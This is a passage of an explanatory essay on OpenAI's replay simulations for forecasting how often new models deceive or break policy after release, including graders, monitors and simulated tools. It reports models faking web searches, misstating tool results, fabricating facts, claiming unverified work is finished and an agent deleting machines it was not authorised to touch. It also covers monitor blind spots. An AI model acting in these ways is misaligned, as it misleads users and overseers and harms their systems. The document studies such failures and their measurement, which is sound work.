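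The old records contain cases like this too, so comparing offline with silent accuracy is still fair as long as treatment hasn't changed. But both figures measure how well the model predicts what happens under ordinary care, not what would happen without it. In the kidney study, for example, researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that the decision to operate depends on the family's wishes, the surgeon's judgement and current guidelines. If surgeons became more cautious about operating, the model's measured accuracy could change even if the model and the condition of the kidneys stayed the same.

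The problem gets worse after release, when staff can see the model's warnings and act on them. Suppose a model in a silent trial warns that 100 patients will seriously deteriorate, and 40 do. If staff had seen the warnings and prevented half of those 40 cases, only 20% of the warnings would have come true, though the model would be just as good and would be helping patients. El Arab and colleagues describe a study in which this feedback made successful models appear to get worse, which could lead a hospital to retrain them when it shouldn't. A silent trial is therefore often a cleaner check on an offline forecast than the results after release.

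### What clinicians do with the score

A silent trial can't show whether clinicians will use the model's output, ignore it or trust it too much. The Stanford researchers studied this separately by taking cases where the model and the doctor disagreed about the likely test result, asking other blood specialists for an estimate, and then showing them the model's. The specialists changed their estimates in only 20% of these cases and never moved one across 50%. Relying more on the model might have helped, since it was about as accurate as the doctors who ordered the tests. The average of the model's and those doctors' probabilities seemed to fit the results better than the doctors' alone, although the study was too small to be sure.

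Clinicians can also fail to catch bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 16 primary care clinics in Kenya where a language model commented on clinicians' notes in 2024. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115. In 67 of those, the recommendation appeared in the final notes. Some clinicians may already have had the same idea, so the 67 cases don't all prove that clinicians trusted the model too much. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all records, although the model's guidance nearly always agreed with local guidelines. The tool also did some good. In 118 cases, the final notes no longer contained a risk that was in the clinician's first version.

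A silent trial would have shown reviewers the 115 harmful recommendations, but not how many would reach a patient's notes or how many of the clinicians' own errors the tool would help correct.

Hospitals need further trials after a silent trial to find out whether the model benefits patients. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign some patients or clinics to get the model, then compare patients' health in the two groups. Joshi and colleagues argue that this comparison is what matters, because an accurate prediction helps only if it improves a decision. A model can predict correctly without helping patients, either because doctors already knew what it predicted or because no treatment would help. Randomised trials are expensive and expose patients to the model's mistakes, so it makes sense to look for faults such as a wrong file format in a silent trial first.

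### Why most chatbot answers lack this check

The silent trials of kidney scans and hospital stays work because the models make predictions. The model's prediction doesn't affect how long a child stays in hospital, so researchers can compare it with the actual length of stay. They can't check the effects of advice this way, because those effects appear only if someone follows the advice.

For *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*, researchers took 493 past hospital admissions and asked a language model which antibiotic to give before the laboratory had identified the infection. The patients had received the drugs their doctors chose, so their recoveries couldn't show how the model's choices would have worked. The researchers instead scored both sets of choices against prescribing rules fixed in advance. The model followed the rules more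 closely than the doctors did, but they warn against treating this as evidence that its choices were safer or better for patients.

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines silent deployment so that researchers may compare a model's output with observed outcomes or with another standard suited to the task. A chatbot's developer can observe outcomes for some requests, for example by running code the chatbot wrote or waiting for the result of an election it was asked to predict. But a user who wants help with a difficult letter to a relative may never report how it went, which leaves the developer with only a grader's judgment.

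## Replaying past conversations through an unreleased model

A grader can't tell a developer whether the letter helped, but its judgement is enough for a forecast that the developer can check after release. OpenAI's deployment simulation, published in June 2026, produces such forecasts from stored conversations. As Williams and colleagues describe it, the procedure runs as follows:

1. From recent conversations with the incumbent, draw user messages at random, giving every eligible message the same chance.
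2. For each message, keep the prefix (the conversation up to and including that message) and delete everything after it, including the incumbent's answer.
3. Have the candidate write the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
4. Search the new answers for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet, and add the important ones to the list.
5. Freeze a grader for each failure on the list, run it on the new answers, and report the share it flags as the forecast.
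6. After release, run the same graders on the candidate's live answers and compare the rates.

The developer searches for failures before grading because a grader counts only the failures it has instructions for. Users have already supplied the prompts, so nobody has to invent ones that might provoke a failure. Whether the developer finds a given failure depends on how many conversations it replays and how good the search is.

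How the developer draws the sample determines what the rate measures. If every user message is equally likely to be drawn, a conversation with 20 messages counts 20 times as much as a conversation with one. That is the right weighting for a rate per answer, because long conversations also produce more answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied a later family of models, describes a slightly different method, in which OpenAI samples conversations uniformly and the candidate model rewrites the final answer. If "final" means the last answer of the original conversation, each conversation counts equally, regardless of length. The two rates would differ for any failure that tends to appear late in a conversation.

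### One conversation from start to finish

In an invented example from late 2025, GPT-5 is in service and GPT-5.1 is the candidate. A user asks for a cheap guesthouse in Porto, and GPT-5 suggests one at €85 a night. She asks what six nights would cost in dollars at today's exchange rate. GPT-5 looks up the rate and answers correctly, and she thanks it.

The sampling software happens to pick her second message. The prefix consists of her first message, GPT-5's suggestion and her question about dollars. The software deletes GPT-5's calculation and her thanks, and another program removes her name and other identifying details.

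GPT-5.1 receives this prefix and can use a browser. It uses the browser as a calculator, typing in "85 × 6 × 1.16", and then tells the user that it has looked up today's rate and the stay will cost $591.60. The figure may be about right, but the model never looked up the rate.

An automated audit of the new answers finds a behaviour outside the known categories. OpenAI called the real version of this behaviour "calculator hacking", in which the model uses the browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The developer writes instructions for a grader to detect the behaviour, then freezes those instructions. The grader flags the Porto answer and, say, 39 others in a sample of 100,000, so the developer forecasts a rate of 40 per 100,000.

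After release, the same grader labels a fresh sample of GPT-5.1's live answers. The check compares two rates rather than pairs of answers, so it does not use the Porto conversation again.

GPT-5's original answer to the Porto question was fine, so reading the old logs would not have revealed the problem. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of that model's release and concluded that the audit would have caught the behaviour in advance. They regard this as limited evidence that the audit is sensitive, because it rests on one fairly common failure.

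### The notation

Williams and colleagues write Y for the incumbent and X for the candidate. D_Y is the distribution of prefixes from Y's conversations, and the software draws each prefix h from it. X→Y means that X answers prefixes from Y's traffic, so the arrow points from the model that answers to the source of the conversations. For a failure category c, r_c(X→Y) is the share of simulated answers that the grader flags, and r_c(X) is the share it flags once X is in service. The forecast is simply that the two will be about equal:

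r_c(X→Y) ≈ r_c(X)

In the Porto example, r_c(5.1→5) is 40 per 100,000. If the grader flags K of N answers, the researchers calculate the rate as (K + ½) / (N + 1) instead of K / N. This correction hardly changes a rate based on 40 failures, but it prevents a forecast of exactly zero for a category with no failures, since the factor by which such a forecast was wrong can't be calculated. With no failures in 200,000 answers, the corrected rate is 0.25 per 100,000.

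A forecast can go wrong because users send the new model different requests, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate the two, the developer replays the released model on its own traffic, which gives r_c(X→X). This uses the right requests, so any gap between it and the live rate comes from the simulation, apart from sampling noise. The overall error is then the product of two factors:

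r_c(X→Y) / r_c(X) = [r_c(X→Y) / r_c(X→X)] × [r_c(X→X) / r_c(X)]

The first factor measures the effect of using old requests, and the second measures the effect of the simulated surroundings. Suppose the forecast is 40 per 100,000, the self-replay gives 25 and the live rate is 50. The forecast is only 20% too low, but the factors are 1.6 (40/25) and 0.5 (25/50), so two larger errors have partly cancelled. They might not cancel in the next forecast.

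The developer can't replay the candidate on the candidate's own traffic until there is some. Before release, it can replay the incumbent on the incumbent's traffic and compare the result with the incumbent's known live rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI also used this self-replay as the baseline for predicting changes. Suppose the incumbent fails 20 times per 100,000 in live use and 30 times in self-replay, and the candidate fails 45 times in replay. Comparing 45 with 20 suggests that failures will more than double. Comparing 45 with 30 suggests a 50% rise, which is the better estimate if the simulation inflates both models' rates by the same factor. The factors may differ if, for example, the simulated browser causes the error and the candidate uses the browser more often.

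### What the graders read

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of failure in ChatGPT. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment, help with violent crime, or encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot emotionally. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, grades conversations for each category using separate instructions. It labels only the last answer in each conversation.

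A grader can usually recognise disallowed content from the answer alone. For the other nine categories, it also receives the candidate's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes while working through a problem. Some categories are defined by that reasoning. For example, a model fabricates facts if it presents something as true although its reasoning indicates that it isn't. If a model gives the wrong year for a treaty because it misremembered, that's an honest mistake, but the same wrong year is a fabrication if the model wrote "I don't know the year, so I'll put 1887" in its reasoning.

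If a later model's reasoning becomes less informative, its measured failure rate will fall even if its behaviour doesn't improve. Suppose GPT-5.4 fabricates facts in 300 of 100,000 answers and its reasoning reveals this 80% of the time, so the grader flags 240. If a successor fabricates just as often but its reasoning reveals this only 40% of the time, the grader would flag only 120, and the measured failure rate would halve. The check after release would undercount fabrications in the same way.

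Williams and colleagues tested how much the graders' access to reasoning matters by replaying conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. For the categories that depend on reasoning, the forecasts missed the live rates by an average factor of 2.5 when the graders could read the reasoning and 3.1 when they couldn't. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.115). Losing the reasoning may therefore reduce forecast accuracy less than the category definitions suggest, but the researchers expect the effect to vary by category, and a large loss of accuracy in one category might not show in the average.

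A model's reasoning can give a misleading picture of its behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes medical questions in which the patient suggests a diagnosis. GPT-5.5's reasoning often expressed caution about the suggestion and didn't cite it as evidence, yet the model tended to choose that diagnosis more often. A grader that read only the reasoning missed this influence. OpenAI found a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol on impossible coding tasks. The model's reasoning often included a plan to disclose that tools weren't working, but its final answer could still present unverified work as finished, so a grader needs to see both the reasoning and the answer to catch the discrepancy.

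### How false alarms can swamp a rare failure

Graders also make ordinary mistakes. On OpenAI's deliberately difficult test prompts, the share of answers flagged as hateful rose from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that the score reflected requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

The problem is worse in a replay of ordinary traffic because real failures are rare there. For GPT-5.4, the live rates in the 20 categories ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 answers. Suppose a failure truly occurs in 5 of 100,000 answers, and a grader that is excellent by most standards catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. The table shows the results this grader would give for an incumbent and two possible candidates, per 100,000 answers.

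| Model | Real failures | Real failures flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 5 | 4.5 | 100 | 104.5 |
| Candidate that fails twice as often | 10 | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| Candidate that fails equally often but whose style confuses the grader slightly more | 5 | 4.5 | 120 | 124.5 |

The incumbent's reported failure rate is about 21 times its true rate. The candidate that fails twice as often as the incumbent looks only 4% worse, while the one that fails equally often looks 19% worse. Because the grader is frozen, all three forecasts could still match the rates measured with it after release. At least half of the grader's flags would be correct only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 4.5 in 100,000 harmless answers.

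A reviewer who read all 104 or 105 of the incumbent's flagged answers would find four or five real failures, and could replace the reported rate with that number. The missed failures are much harder to find, because they occur only about once in every 200,000 answers.

OpenAI ran into this difficulty with its grader for fabricated facts. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it replayed ChatGPT conversations through the model, and the grader flagged the new model's responses more often than GPT-5.4's. OpenAI suspected that the software that removes personal details was causing false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other. It doesn't explain how, but a model might fill in a detail that the software had removed, and the grader might then flag that detail as fabricated.

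This explanation didn't convince thezvi, who reviewed the system card in the blog post *GPT 5.5*. He accepts that it could be right, but argues that a developer who hasn't had time to investigate should assume the worst. That is a sensible rule for a release decision. An investigation need not take long, because reading a few hundred flagged answers from each model would probably settle the matter. Eleven weeks later, in the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI still described this grader as having lower precision, meaning that a smaller share of its flags are correct. OpenAI also cautioned that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare failures in general.

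### Replaying agents that use tools

A replay is harder to set up for an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session to read files, run programs and contact other computers, and each result affects what the agent does next. By the time of the replay, many of those files will have changed.

The developer also can't give an untested agent live tools during a replay, because the agent could destroy real data while the developer is trying to estimate how often it would do so. An OpenAI staff member authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server). The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. Some unsaved work may have been lost.

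OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools. The candidate issues a command as usual, and this tool simulator returns a response that looks like the real tool's output. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues had used a language model in this way to test agents for risky behaviour. Without other information, a simulator has to guess what a file contains or how an internal service responds, so Williams and colleagues gave theirs four aids.

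The simulator has access to the original run, including the earlier model's actions and what the tools returned. If the candidate issues the same command, it gets the same result, and if it issues a similar one, the simulator can adapt the earlier result. This also reproduces tool failures, such as a service being offline, which matters because agents often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly. The original run is less useful when the candidate takes a very different approach from the earlier model.

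OpenAI also restores the code as it stood at the time, including files the user had not yet added to the project's recorded history. This copy sits in a container isolated from other systems. When a command needs nothing beyond the code, the simulator can run it there and return the real output.

The simulator has a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions, which it can use to see what a particular tool's output typically looks like. It also has read-only access to some network services, so it can look up what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

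A simulated session therefore mixes real and invented results. Suppose the candidate tests a program, reads a bug report and posts a comment on it. The test can run in the container, and the simulator can fetch the bug report through its read-only access, but it has to make up the confirmation that the comment was posted.

### Can a model tell the simulated session from the real one?

To measure the simulator's realism, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4. They drew the sessions uniformly from those for which they had the complete state of the code. GPT-5.5 then redid the final turn of each session with simulated tools. GPT-5.4, instructed to act as a discriminator, was given the shared prefix and both versions of the final turn in random order, and had to pick the real one. Random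 guessing would select the simulated version half the time.

OpenAI's two system cards describe similar tests, one with fewer aids and one with a newer candidate and discriminator.

| Test | Simulator's aids | Discriminator | Simulated version taken for the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | None | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.5 system card | Original run and code | GPT-5.4 | 47.5% |
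| Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | All four | GPT-5.4 | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 system card, GPT-5.6 Sol | All four | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% |

The aids made the simulation more convincing. Williams and colleagues report that each one they tested seemed to help on its own and that the benefits added up. The 47.5% result suggests that most of the improvement came from the original run and the code, although the two GPT-5.5 tests may have differed in other ways.

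A score near 50% doesn't prove that the simulation is accurate, because a discriminator that can't do the task will also score 50%. The researchers tried to guard against this by alternately improving the simulator's and the discriminator's instructions over eight rounds. But GPT-5.4 produced the original runs, imitated the tools and judged the results, so it may have missed its own characteristic mistakes. The simulated version won less often when GPT-5.6 Sol was the discriminator. Sol may be a better judge, but it was also the new candidate, and its replayed runs may have been harder to simulate.

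The score is also an average, so opposite effects could cancel out. The real version came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated one from GPT-5.5. A discriminator might identify the simulated version in some sessions by a false tool response, mistake it for the real one in others because GPT-5.5's work is tidier, and still score near 50%.

A simulated response can also be plausible but wrong in a way that changes what the agent does next. Suppose the candidate requests a confidential file that the real system would have refused to provide, but the simulator returns a convincing one. The discriminator doesn't flag the file, and the candidate carries on. If the request had been refused, the candidate might have looked for someone else's password to get around the refusal. The simulation would miss this failure because the refusal never happened.

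The failures that matter most are also too rare to noticeably affect the score. If one session in 10,000 involves a serious failure, 120,000 sessions contain about 12. The simulator could get all 12 wrong and the score would still round to 49.5%. These may well be the hardest sessions to simulate, because a candidate that does something new departs from the original run.

A more direct test is whether the simulation reproduces real failure rates. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own internal coding sessions and found rates similar to the real ones across categories of misbehaviour, or, in OpenAI's more cautious wording, "just about, within error bars". This is better evidence than the discriminator's score because OpenAI wants to forecast failure rates. But it's also the easiest case for the simulator, since GPT-5.4 is likely to repeat many of its earlier commands, and the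 original run already contains the responses to those. A new model will probably diverge more often.

### What became of the internal forecasts

Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI used this kind of replay to compare its behaviour in coding sessions with GPT-5.4's. A monitor, serving as the grader, rated misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave slightly more often, almost always in minor ways. The patterns that became more common included the model treating existing work as its own, ignoring limits on which code it could change, and taking action when the user had only asked a question. The rate at level 3, the most serious that occurred, was 0.01% for both models. Because of rounding, each rate could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%, so one could be up to three times the other.

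OpenAI found no new kind of severe misbehaviour in the replay, but this is weak reassurance because, in its own tests, the monitor often underrated failures that its instructions didn't describe. On 21 real sessions that staff had rated level 3, the monitor gave at least that rating 97.6% of the time. Researchers then removed the description of each known category from the monitor's instructions to simulate failures nobody had anticipated. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. Staff at the time mainly read sessions rated 3 or 4, so they could easily have overlooked a serious but unfamiliar failure. OpenAI was developing further checks to find unusual cases with lower ratings.

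Some of the replayed prefixes came from sessions in which staff were already using an earlier version of GPT-5.5. Using these sessions probably made the requests more like those the final version would get, but it also meant that some staff had already been exposed to a similar model before the replays were used to forecast the finished model's behaviour and what would happen in wider use.

The GPT-5.6 system card does not compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts for internal coding with what happened. For ChatGPT, OpenAI says it changed its simulation pipeline too much to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly, and promises to prioritise such checks. The severity ratings for coding sessions also aren't directly comparable between the two cards. OpenAI could have avoided this by running the old procedure alongside the new one until it had checked the forecasts.

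The replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more level 3 actions than GPT-5.5, and according to the card, OpenAI saw "increases of similar magnitude" when it monitored real internal use. The prediction was right about the direction and apparently close on the size, but the card's text doesn't give numbers for either increase. Here too, some of the replayed sessions came from staff using an earlier version of Sol.

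A later replay shows why it matters that the graders depend on written reasoning. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, OpenAI describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also reports in Astra's system card that Astra's monitorability, meaning how much a monitor can infer from its reasoning, is lower than Sol's. Astra may well behave better, but some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer recognises. OpenAI could check how much by having people read a sample of both models' unflagged sessions and judge them by what the agents did to files and systems, without relying on the reasoning.

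## How close replay forecasts came to the rates seen after release

OpenAI has published few numbers on how its forecasts for coding agents turned out. For ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues report both replay forecasts and the rates they measured after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four successive models from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 came from GPT-5.4. They made forecasts in 20 categories of failure for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, for a total of 60.

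All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out ChatGPT Enterprise customers, OpenAI staff, temporary chats, and conversations with attached files. The results therefore don't show how well replay predicts failures in answers about an uploaded contract, for example.

Replay takes work, so it is worth using only if it predicts better than simpler methods. The simplest is to assume that the candidate will fail as often as the incumbent does in live use, a rate the developer already knows. Williams and colleagues also tried OpenAI's difficult test prompts, which had drawn bad answers from earlier models. These prompts allow a comparison in nine of the 20 categories, all of them disallowed content. The researchers predicted whether a rate would rise or fall by checking whether the new model did better or worse on the prompts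 than its predecessor. To predict GPT-5.4's rate in a category, they plotted the three earlier models' test scores against their live rates on logarithmic scales, fitted a straight line, and read off the rate for GPT-5.4's score. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so a bad estimate may come from the fit as much as from the prompts.

### Predicting a rise or a fall

Nine categories across three releases give 27 cases for testing whether replay and the difficult prompts predicted the direction of change.

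| Change in the live rate | Cases | Replay right | Difficult prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

OpenAI emphasises the first row, which covers only large changes and where replay was right 92% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the 92% in its key points without mentioning that limit. Over all 27 cases, replay was right 74% of the time. It did little better than chance on the smaller changes, but that matters less because a developer seldom needs to know in advance that violent content will go from 11.4 to 13.7 per 100,000 answers.

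Forecasts from the difficult prompts missed six of the 13 large changes, three of them in extremist content. Every model had a 0% failure rate on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, and the researchers counted this as wrong. That is fair, since a test that never registers a failure can't predict a rise. But the replay forecasts for extremist content also rested on very little data. Replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would produce such content more often because the rate in replay rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, which in a sample of about 200,000 conversations is roughly the difference between one flagged answer and two.

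Without the extremism cases, replay correctly predicted the direction of nine of the ten remaining large changes, and the difficult prompts seven. Across changes of all sizes, replay was right on 17 of 24 and the difficult prompts on 16. Replay's overall lead in predicting direction therefore comes almost entirely from extremism, a very rare failure.

The sample of 13 cases is also small. The 95% interval around 12 out of 13 runs from 64% to almost 100%, and it assumes that the cases are independent, which is probably untrue of categories measured on the same model. Nine of the 13 come from retrospective studies of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, in which the researchers made the forecasts after the models had been in use. A retrospective success is weaker evidence than a correct forecast made without knowledge of the result, although nothing suggests that the researchers adjusted the method to fit.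 Only four of the large changes concern GPT-5.4. Replay got all four right, and the difficult prompts got two right.

Replay's advantage is clearer in the deception categories, where OpenAI had no difficult prompts to compare it with. Across all 20 categories, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

### Predicting the rate

Across the 60 forecasts, the predicted and live rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. According to OpenAI, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The largest errors were around ten times the typical one.

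The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some failures are over a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this broad ranking right will correlate strongly with the live rates. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, which cover 20 categories, the replay forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the live rates, and reusing GPT-5.2's rates gives about 0.87. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

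The two methods went wrong in different places, however. The table gives seven of the 20 categories, in failures per 100,000 answers.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, live | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
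| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the best result in the study. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented the results of its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and replay predicted the new rate to within 5%. A no-change forecast cannot predict such a rise. Replay also correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would make fewer needless requests for confirmation.

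Replay predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall by half, but it rose by a fifth. Answers that encourage users to depend emotionally on the chatbot became two and a half times as common, a rise that replay also missed. Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low, seven were too high and one was right to the first decimal place. Forecasts that are too low are worse for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because they make the model look safer than it is.

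### The test against assuming no change

Williams and colleagues had committed to a formal test of whether replay beats the no-change forecast. They registered their forecasts, hypotheses and statistical methods with the Open Science Framework, a public archive where researchers can record their analysis plans before they see the data.

The test scores each forecast by its negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprised someone who believed the forecast would be by the live result. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N live answers, the score is

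−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. Suppose two forecasts are both too low by a factor of two, one for a failure that occurs 300 times per 100,000 answers and the other for one that occurs 3 times. The error on the common failure adds 100 times as much to the score, so a few common failures can determine the result. The factor-based measure treats the two errors as equal.

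This happened with GPT-5.4. The table shows how much worse (+) or better (−) replay scored than the no-change forecast, multiplied by 100,000 for readability.

| Category | Replay's score minus the no-change score |
|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | +57.0 |
| Lying about tools | −97.4 |
| The other 17 together | +5.4 |
| All 20 | +64.6 |

Replay scored better than the assumption that nothing changes in 11 of the 20 categories, but worse in total. The p-value was 0.66, so if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to replay about two times in three. The study therefore gives no evidence that replay forecasts GPT-5.4's rates better than that assumption. The result depends heavily on three categories, however, so it doesn't show that replay is useless. An accurate forecast for fabricated facts alone would have given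 replay the better total score.

Williams and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which favours the no-change forecast, and replay has a constant bias that hurts its accuracy most when the live rate changes little. In support, they report that replay came closer than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less.

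This division favours replay in the first group by construction. That group contains only categories whose rate changed by at least 1.5, so a no-change forecast is always wrong by at least 1.5 there and always within 1.5 in the rest. A developer can't use this division to choose between the methods, because nobody knows before release which rates will change, but can treat a large predicted change as a reason to look more closely. A developer who did this for GPT-5.4 would have looked into lying about tools, where there was a real problem, but would have been falsely reassured about fabricated facts.

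### What OpenAI predicted in March and what it predicted in April

The replay forecasts in the tables above are not the ones OpenAI had when it released GPT-5.4. The team made two sets:

- **5–6 March 2026:** OpenAI published its first forecasts in the model's system card, and the team registered its forecasts the next day.
- **12–26 March:** These two weeks supplied the live conversations for the test.
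- **20 April:** The team registered new forecasts, having made the replay more realistic.
- **21 April:** A member of the team looked at the live results for the first time.

Williams and colleagues describe the 6 March registration as earlier than the release, but the card's date and the start of the test period, which they had set at seven days after release, both suggest a release on 5 March. A time zone difference might explain the discrepancy. It hardly matters, because the conversations used for the test didn't exist yet at the time of registration.

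The April revision matters more. By then GPT-5.4 had been in use for over six weeks, so nobody could have used the new forecasts to decide whether to release it. But the team hadn't seen the live rates, so it couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to match them. Williams and colleagues therefore call the April forecasts "outcome-blinded". In its summary for a general audience, OpenAI calls them "pre-registered", which is accurate but likely to make readers think the forecasts were made before the release.

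The first forecasts better reflect what a developer would have known at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives them for 11 kinds of disallowed content, as the percentage of answers that comply with its policies. Converting them into failures per 100,000 answers makes them comparable with the April forecasts and the live rates.

| Failure | March forecast | April forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
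|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 47.1 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 46.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 22.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 20.1 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 9.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

The revised April forecasts were closer to the live rate than the March forecasts in 8 of the 11 categories, and the median error fell from a factor of about 1.9 to about 1.6. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a median error of about 1.5 in the same categories, well below that of the March forecasts.

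The March forecasts also mostly got the direction of change wrong. The card's figures imply a fall in eight of the 11 categories and a rise in three, but the later live rates moved in the predicted direction in only four of the 11. This comparison is rough because the card and the paper give somewhat different rates for GPT-5.2 (59.5 and 88.7 per 100,000 for sexual content, for example), and OpenAI may have changed its measurements between the two. The count is four out of 11 with either set of GPT-5.2 rates.

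In 10 of the 11 categories, the live rate was higher than the March forecast. OpenAI had expected live rates to be lower, because the forecasts did not account for other safeguards that block some bad answers before users see them. It used the forecasts mainly to look for large deteriorations and took them as a sign that "very significant increases" were unlikely. Whether that was right depends on what counts as very significant. The card had forecast a 41% fall in answers that encourage emotional reliance. Their rate instead at least doubled, though they remained rare at about 1 in 3,000.

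### Corrections made after the results were known

The second registered hypothesis was that replay would predict rates better than the difficult prompts did. The researchers tested both hypotheses by assuming that the two methods being compared were equally good, so that the difference between their scores in each category was equally likely to have had the opposite sign. Nine categories give 2⁹ = 512 ways to assign the signs, and the p-value is the share of these that favour replay at least as much as the observed result.

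Williams and colleagues report the outcome for the March forecasts, the April forecasts and a final analysis with corrected inputs.

| Analysis | Replay better than no change | p | Replay better than difficult prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March forecasts | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April forecasts | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

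After seeing the live rates, the team found two mistakes in what it had registered. A programming error had made the estimates from the difficult prompts worse. The team had also miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast less accurate. Replay did less well in both comparisons after the corrections, and the researchers, to their credit, published both sets of results.

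The p-value of 0.047 still calls for caution because researchers who know the results may unintentionally search harder for some errors than for others. For this reason, Williams and colleagues don't treat the final comparison as confirmation of their hypothesis. The only forecasts made around release gave p = 0.13, which most researchers would not count as evidence of an advantage.

Much of replay's advantage over the difficult prompts comes from categories where those prompts gave almost no information. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, which the fitted line converted to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. Replay predicted 12.0, and the live rate was 11.4. For extremist content, the three earlier models had all scored zero, so there was no relationship to fit. The prompts predicted 0.1 per 100,000, replay predicted 1.3, and the live rate was 4.6. OpenAI didn't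 design these prompts to measure rates, and beating them is a weaker test than beating a forecast based on the previous model's rate.

### Calculator hacking and the source of the largest errors

The best evidence that replay can reveal new failures comes from the retrospective audit of GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic in the browser and presents it as a web search, was the most common deceptive behaviour the study tracked. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT across the four releases. Replay's forecast for calculator hacking was also its least accurate.

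For GPT-5.4, the replay forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The no-change forecast of 11.0 was closer, too low by a factor of about three. The replay forecast corresponds to about three flagged answers in the whole sample, so auditors could easily have overlooked the behaviour if GPT-5.4 had been the first model to show it.

The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own live conversations, to separate the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations from that of the replay environment. The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect replay environment, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The old conversations can therefore account for a factor of at most about 2.5 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, which leaves a factor of at least about 8 (21 /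 2.5) for the environment. This implies that GPT-5.4, replayed on its own conversations, showed this behaviour at most about 4 times per 100,000 answers, compared with 35 times per 100,000 in live use.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a software difference. They had generated the replayed answers with a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. They don't explain how the difference affected calculator hacking in particular, but that behaviour consists of misusing a browser, so it could easily have been affected if the replayed model's browser, or its instructions for using it, differed from the real ones.

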